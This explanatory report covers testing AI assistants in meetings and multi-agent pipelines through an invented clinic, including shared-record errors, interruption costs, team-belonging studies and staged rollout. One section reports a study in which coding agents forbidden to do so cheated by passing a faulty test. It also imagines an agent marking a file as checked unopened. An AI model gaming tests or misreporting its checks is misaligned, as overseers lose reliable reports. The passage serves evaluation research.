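Wan and colleagues argue that a question uses only part of the record, so a model can still answer correctly if the false facts are in another part. When GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash explained their decisions on patient cases, false facts appeared in about 61 to 72% of explanations for wrong decisions and 14 to 19% of those for right ones. This is only suggestive, because an explanation can omit what the model used. The better evidence is that accuracy generally rose as the researchers replaced more of the false facts in the record with true ones.

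A further test used 100 patient cases in which the system had answered correctly but false facts remained in its record. A model then used the record to write a fuller plan, covering diagnosis, risks, treatment and next steps. In 43% of these cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the correct description. For one patient, the correct description and the record both led to the right answer to the original question, hypogonadism. But the plan based on the correct description diagnosed Prader–Willi syndrome, while the false facts in the record shifted the diagnosis towards type 1 diabetes.

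The 43% probably overstates the effect of false facts alone, because the systems' records also tend to lack true ones. Removing only the false facts from each record and writing the plan again would show how much harm they did. Even so, a correct answer was poor evidence that the record was safe to reuse.

### What ReGround's checking improves

Wan and colleagues also built a system called ReGround, which checks the facts before it answers:

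1. A model finds the two agents whose statements conflict most. The other agents' evidence for and against each decides which of the two becomes a suspect. This happens three times, with the shared description kept out of sight so that its false statements can't influence the result.
2. The system compares the three suspects' statements with those of the remaining agents and names one suspect as unreliable.
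3. It splits the shared description into single facts and keeps only those that the trusted agents' evidence supports. It adds the trusted agents' own facts and writes a new record.
4. It answers the question from this record.

The table averages the published scores over the same 21 combinations.

| % | Guessing | Standard discussion | ReGround | One model with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
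| Identifying the unreliable agent | about 15 | 14.3 | 58.1 | 74.6 |
| Rebuilding the record | unclear | 43.1 | 73.8 | 87.9 |
| Answering the question | 25 | 64.7 | 73.6 | 87.3 |

ReGround improved the record by about 31 points and the answers by 9. A developer who measured only answers would miss most of the benefit. With GPT-4o on the first set of patient cases, ReGround also used about 19,000 tokens per case, compared with 52,000 for the standard discussion.

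Finding the unreliable agent is still a weak point. On the second set of patient cases, telling GPT-4o which agent was unreliable raised the share of correct answers from 66.1% to 83.7%. Both systems also had the advantage of being told that exactly one agent was unreliable. In harder versions, ReGround raised accuracy on the question from 45.2% to 60.8% when three agents were misled, and from 26.4% to 49.7% when every agent had some false information.

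Step 3 can remove true facts, because it deletes any statement in the shared description that no trusted agent can confirm. If only the shared description mentioned the clinic's phone bookings, ReGround would delete that statement. For a record that people will rely on later, it would be safer to mark the statement as unconfirmed and have an agent ask Femi.

### Cheating in teams with a shared record

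A shared record can also show agents how their teammates behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. Some cheated by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade. Agents running on GPT-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

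In teams that shared a record of each member's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round. The record was still empty then, so nobody could have been following a teammate's example. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, the instruction that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

A higher rate of cheating in a team is not enough to show that agents copy one another, because the team's instructions may differ too.

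At the clinic, the data agent might mark the export as checked without opening the second file. If the supplier agent sees this in the record, it might start skipping its own checks. A tester could find out by giving the supplier agent the same instructions with each of two records that differ only in whether the data agent opened the file.

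## Using test results to decide on collaborative roles

After testing an assistant, the clinic still has to decide what job to give it. The choice depends largely on which mistakes the assistant makes and whether anyone can catch them before they do harm. An assistant that often speaks at the wrong moment might still take good notes, and one with excellent timing might be a poor choice to negotiate with the supplier.

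### What current products do

Claude Meetings, released in beta in November 2026, joins video calls as a visible participant. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Meetings, now in beta* (2026), it writes notes and action items, and drafts documents while people talk. People can ask it questions aloud or in the meeting chat, and by default it answers in writing. It asks permission before using someone's connected tools. When the request comes by voice, it asks each time who is speaking, which is sensible because software often mislabels voices. By default, it doesn't join calls that include anyone from outside the organisation.

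Each meeting gets a page with the notes and transcript. Colleagues on the invitation can open it even if they missed all or part of the meeting. If Dalia mentions the technician's operation while Femi is out taking his call, he can read about it afterwards.

Microsoft offers a similar agent called Facilitator for Teams meetings. It takes notes that everyone can edit, summarises decisions and open questions, and answers questions in the chat. If it finds no agenda, it prompts people to set goals for the meeting. Everyone can see what a participant asks Facilitator and how it replies, whereas Microsoft keeps each user's exchanges with its Copilot assistant private. Femi could therefore ask Copilot what he had missed without the others knowing, but they would see the question if he asked Facilitator. Administrators can allow or block Facilitator, but Microsoft says that nobody can customise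 it, so a group can't set it to contribute less often.

ChatGPT Space is a shared workspace, not a participant in meetings. According to Keverenge's *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* (2026), people and AI edit the same documents there, with help from ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex or OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots. Tests of turn-taking are therefore of little use here, but tests of the shared record matter a great deal. Space launched for some subscribers in September 2026, and Bonifacic's *OpenAI brings its collaborative Space hubs to Plus users* (2026) reported its extension to the Plus plan in November. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to an AI in a group conversation was group chats, described in its *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025). In July 2026, OpenAI stopped people from creating new group chats and began making existing ones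 read-only.

Some products take on tasks between meetings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an agent that joins selected channels in Slack, a workplace chat service, and takes work from anyone in them. A clinic using it would want to know how it handles conflicting instructions from Femi and Ruth.

These companies' descriptions cover features and permissions. To choose between the products, the clinic would also need error rates, such as how often the notes assign a task to the wrong person, and it will probably have to measure those itself. Research on other systems is a poor substitute. For example, Microsoft researchers' ProMediate experiments tested mediators on simulated parties, not Facilitator on real meetings.

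### Five roles and their tests

The table sets out what an assistant needs for each of five roles, including that of a delegate standing in for somebody absent.

| Role | What it has to track | Costliest error | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taker | Who said what, and which decisions still stand | A wrong decision or task owner that people act on | Swap speaker labels, or reverse a decision late in the meeting, and check every action item |
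| Facilitator | Who is being addressed, who has the floor, who hasn't yet agreed | Interrupting so much that people talk less to one another | Replay whole meetings, including long stretches that call for silence, then compare live meetings with and without it |
| Delegate | When the absent person would speak, what they would say, what it may reveal | Agreeing to something, or revealing something, that the person would not have | Keep the meeting the same and change whom it represents, then have others ask it for private facts |
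| Negotiator | Each party's priorities, open offers, promises, its own client's limits | A binding deal that breaks the client's limits | Swap the other side's priorities, or change the client's limit partway through |
| Pipeline agent | What the next agent needs, and what is in the shared record | A false or missing fact that later agents rely on | Include a fact that only a later task needs, then check the whole record |

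The roles require some of the same abilities, but the same mistake can do much more harm in one role than in another. If a note-taker writes that Owen accepted the 30th, he can correct the notes before anyone uses them. If a delegate tells the supplier that Owen accepts the 30th, the supplier may book staff for that day. A note-taker with a 5% error rate could therefore be acceptable even if a delegate with a 1% error rate is not.

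This only works if somebody reads the notes. Syracuse University's *Meeting Summaries with Claude* tells staff to review every summary, and points out that automatic transcripts cover only the main meeting room. If part of the group moves to a breakout room and changes the date there, even a perfect note-taker will record the old one. A reviewer who was in the breakout room can catch that mistake, which won't show up when the summary is compared with the transcript.

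### Why most of an assistant's remarks can be unwanted

In this invented example, an hour-long meeting at the clinic contains 300 pauses at which an assistant could speak, but it should speak at only 20 of them. In tests on earlier recordings, the assistant spoke at 80% of the pauses where it should have and stayed silent at 70% of those where it should have stayed silent.

| | Speaks | Stays silent | Total |
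|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses that call for the assistant | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Other pauses | 84 | 196 | 280 |

Only 16 of the assistant's 100 contributions are wanted, and people hear an unwanted remark about every 43 seconds. Yet its balanced accuracy is 75%, well above the 60 to 65% that *Speak or Stay Silent* reports for Gemini 3.1 Pro without extra training.

The reason is that there are 14 times as many pauses that call for silence. If π is the share of pauses that call for the assistant, s the share of those it catches, and f its false interruption rate, then

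wanted share of contributions = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

Here π is 20/300, s is 0.8 and f is 0.3, which gives 0.16. A test in which half of the pauses call for speech would give 0.73 for the same assistant.

Whether 84 interruptions are too many depends on what the 16 useful contributions are worth. With c_i and c_m again as the costs of an interruption and a missed contribution, an assistant that never speaks misses all 20 chances, at a cost of 20c_m. The talking assistant costs 4c_m + 84c_i. It is better than silence only if

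16c_m > 84c_i,

so a missed contribution has to be more than 5.25 times as bad as an interruption. If the assistant still catches 80% of its chances, the highest acceptable false interruption rate is

f = 16c_m / 280c_i, or about 0.057 × c_m/c_i.

| Missed contribution costs as much as | Highest acceptable false interruption rate | Interruptions per meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 interruption | 5.7% | 16 |
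| 3 interruptions | 17% | 48 |
| 5 interruptions | 29% | 80 |
| 10 interruptions | 57% | 160 |

The last row is unrealistic because the formula treats every interruption as equally disruptive. By the hundredth, people will have stopped listening, so even the useful remarks will help less. The clinic should therefore also limit the total number of interruptions.

Changing how the assistant delivers its contributions can help as much as improving its judgement. Suppose a chat message disrupts the meeting a fifth as much as a spoken remark. The 84 interruptions would then disrupt the meeting about as much as 17 spoken ones, and the assistant would be worth having if a missed contribution is more than 1.05 times as bad as a spoken interruption. This assumes that people read the chat in time.

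The clinic would also need data from more than one meeting. With only 20 pauses that call for the assistant, the standard error of the 80% rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points, so the assistant's true rate could plausibly be from 62% to 98%.

### How an assistant can change the people around it

Recordings can provide these error rates, but they can't show how people would react to what the assistant says. To study those reactions, Nixon, Choi and colleagues had 33 teams of three discuss by text chat whether to send rescuers to a climber stranded in a storm (*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, July 2026). Seventeen teams were all students, and the other 16 had two students and an AI playing a fellow student called Clever Lamarr. The teams had 18 minutes, and partway through they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings.

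The researchers measured how far each person's messages took up what others had written (responsivity) and how far others took up theirs (social impact). They also asked the students whether they felt valued, accepted and connected, and combined the answers into a belonging score. The table gives the students' averages, as reported in SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026).

| | Two students and an AI | Three students |
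|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Social impact | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

The AI talked the most in all 16 of its teams, and its messages contained less new information than the students' did. The students' responsivity and social impact were about a third lower than in the all-student teams. The students also felt that influence was less equally shared. The difference in belonging was borderline significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

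The AI's responsivity and social impact did not differ significantly from the students'. Someone who scored only the AI's messages might have called it repetitive but engaged, and missed what happened between the two people.

The study is weaker evidence that the AI itself caused the change. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, points out that the teams with an AI had two people while the others had three, and groups of different sizes talk differently anyway. Adding teams of two students with no AI would help separate the effect of the AI from that of group size. The students' participation scores were lower, but if the researchers measured participation as a share of the conversation, a talkative AI would lower those scores even if the students typed as much as usual.

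Nixon and colleagues also found that students felt less valued in teams where the AI took up more of the conversation, with a correlation of −0.52. With only 16 teams, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.81 to −0.03, so the link could be strong or almost absent. The researchers didn't vary how much the AI talked. A direct way to test its effect would be to give some teams the same AI but let it write only when a student asked it something.

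They conclude that the negative effect was immediate, because the gap between the two kinds of team didn't change detectably during the session. But with 33 teams talking for 18 minutes, the study could easily have missed a gradual change. The AI ran on a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the teams were made up of students with no leader. Graffius concludes that the results apply to talkative AI personas without a defined role, not to AI teammates in general. That seems right, and the results are therefore relevant to anyone thinking of adding such a persona to a meeting.

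A similar pattern appeared in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), in which people and an AI jointly controlled a simulated vehicle, with the AI handling the thrust. The AI communicated more often and for longer than its human teammates. As the task got harder, teams with an AI communicated less than all-human teams. The researchers suggest that this may have contributed to worse performance, though they didn't test it separately.

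AI can also help people who work together. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, found that individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. Those individuals used the AI as a tool and decided when to consult it, while Clever Lamarr joined the discussion as a member. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that the clinic should test the AI's role as well as the model.

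A survey at the clinic should ask people separately whether the assistant feels like a colleague and whether it is useful. *Out of sync* (2026) followed 17 undergraduate teams through five weekly sessions with an AI that decided when to step in. Some teams had a supportive version and others had one that challenged their thinking. The researchers found that calling the AI a teammate and finding it useful were separate judgements.

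### From recordings to wider authority

The clinic can introduce an assistant in stages, each testing something the previous one couldn't. The order below is a practical proposal, and nobody has compared it with other approaches.

1. The clinic replays recordings of its own meetings, with matched pairs suited to the intended role. It includes meetings in which the assistant has nothing to add, so that unnecessary remarks count against it.
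2. In a silent trial, the assistant follows live meetings and logs what it would have said and when, without showing anyone. Afterwards, the participants mark each remark as welcome, unwelcome or too late. This brings in the clinic's real microphones and the assistant's real delays, but people still can't react to it.
3. Under supervision, the assistant posts in the chat, and a person approves any message that leaves the meeting. The clinic decides at random which meetings include it, then compares how often people take up one another's points and whether they feel heard.
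4. The assistant gets permission to act alone on one kind of task at a time, starting with tasks that are easy to reverse. It might move an entry in the staff calendar long before it confirms a date with the supplier.

Before the trial begins, while nobody has an interest in defending the assistant, Ruth should decide what would move it back a stage. It could go back to drafting messages for approval after a single unauthorised promise, or a single disclosure like the one about the technician's operation. If fewer than half of its remarks are welcome in two meetings running, it could go back to answering only when asked. The clinic should also act if people start talking less to one another, even if all the assistant's remarks are correct.

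A clean record is weak evidence that an assistant is safe from rare but serious errors. An assistant that makes unauthorised promises 5% of the time would still get through 60 cases without an error 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, of the time. In general, n independent cases without an error rule out only error rates above roughly 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the clinic would need about 3,000 clean cases. It will never run that many trials, so it makes sense to require a person's approval permanently for promises that would do serious harm if broken.

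Requiring approval has drawbacks too. Ruth has to read every draft, and after a month of good ones she may approve them without looking. The clinic could occasionally include a draft with a known mistake, such as the 14th instead of the 18th, and see whether she notices. If she often misses these mistakes, the supervised stage provides much less protection than it appears to.

### When the conditions change

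An assistant that does well at Ruth's table may do worse in a meeting of twelve. Each person can have a belief about what each of the others knows, which makes 12 pairs to track among four people and 132 among twelve. Larger groups also have more people who can answer a question, so the assistant may be needed at a smaller share of the pauses. If it were needed at only 10 of the 300 pauses, the assistant from the example would speak usefully 8 times and interrupt 87 times. The share of its remarks that were wanted would fall from 16% to about 8%, even though it judged each kind of pause as accurately as before.

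Languages also differ in the clues they give about who is meant. In French, "tu" shows that the speaker is addressing one person, which the English "you" doesn't, while "vous" can mean one person or several. Japanese speakers often leave the pronoun out. Translating an English test may add or remove such clues, so the clinic should use conversations originally held in the language of its meetings. It should also check whether the product officially supports that language. Microsoft says that its Channel Agent, which works in Teams channels, officially supports only US English.

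The clinic can test how much noisy audio contributes to the assistant's mistakes by giving it two transcripts of the same meeting, one that a person has corrected and one straight from the device on the table. If the assistant gives Dalia's task to Owen only when it reads the uncorrected one, better microphones may help more than a better model. If it makes the same mistake with both, the microphones are not the cause.

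Updated models need testing again, even when they are better on average. Suppose the old version answers 170 of the clinic's 200 private test questions correctly and the new one answers 176. The new version may have fixed 14 of the old one's errors and made 8 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 29% of the time, so the improvement may not be real. The clinic should still examine the 8 new errors. If they include telling Femi about the operation, the clinic should not let the new version answer him unsupervised, whatever its total score. The products in current use run on the provider's servers and can change at any time, so the clinic should ask the provider to announce updates and also repeat a few of the tests every month.

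### Limiting the role or waiting for a better model

Limiting the assistant's role may achieve more than waiting for a model with better judgement, and the clinic can do it at once. Suppose that at 12 of the 20 pauses where the assistant should speak, somebody has asked it a question by name, and the clinic now lets it speak only when asked this way. It answers all 12 questions and twice responds by mistake to a remark that only mentions it.

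| | Useful | Unwanted | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to speak at any pause | 16 | 84 | 4 |
| Speaks only when asked | 12 | 2 | 8 |

The limit prevents 82 interruptions but also blocks four useful contributions. The unrestricted assistant would be better only if a missed contribution were more than 20.5 times as bad as an interruption. Without the limit, a model would have to cut its false interruption rate from 30% to 0.7% to interrupt as rarely.

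A more capable model might also make some problems worse. *The New Social Image* (2026) examined how people saw an AI team member that varied in competence and proactivity, or how readily it acted unprompted. People often saw a highly competent, proactive AI as dominant or boss-like, and it made the team lead's role seem smaller. A competent but less proactive AI seemed more like a teammate. These findings are about perceptions, not the team's work, but they suggest that if Ruth's assistant gets better at chairing a meeting, people may start looking to it instead of her.

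Limits are most reliable when they don't depend on the model's judgement. Someone can talk an assistant out of following an instruction not to email the supplier, but an assistant without access to the email account can't send the message, even if it is confused about who gave the order. Anthropic uses a similar limit when it keeps Claude out of calls with outsiders by default, which avoids having to judge, remark by remark, what a guest may hear.

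The strongest objection to an assistant that speaks only when asked is that people don't know what they have missed. Femi, for example, wouldn't think to check the date before putting up his notice. The clinic could make a narrow exception and let the assistant post in the chat when somebody states a date that differs from the last one the group agreed on. The assistant would still have to keep an accurate record of decisions, but it wouldn't have to judge at every pause whether the group would like to hear from it. The clinic can test the exception with pairs of meetings in which the date changes in only one, and with other meetings in which somebody mentions the old date only to explain why the group dropped it.
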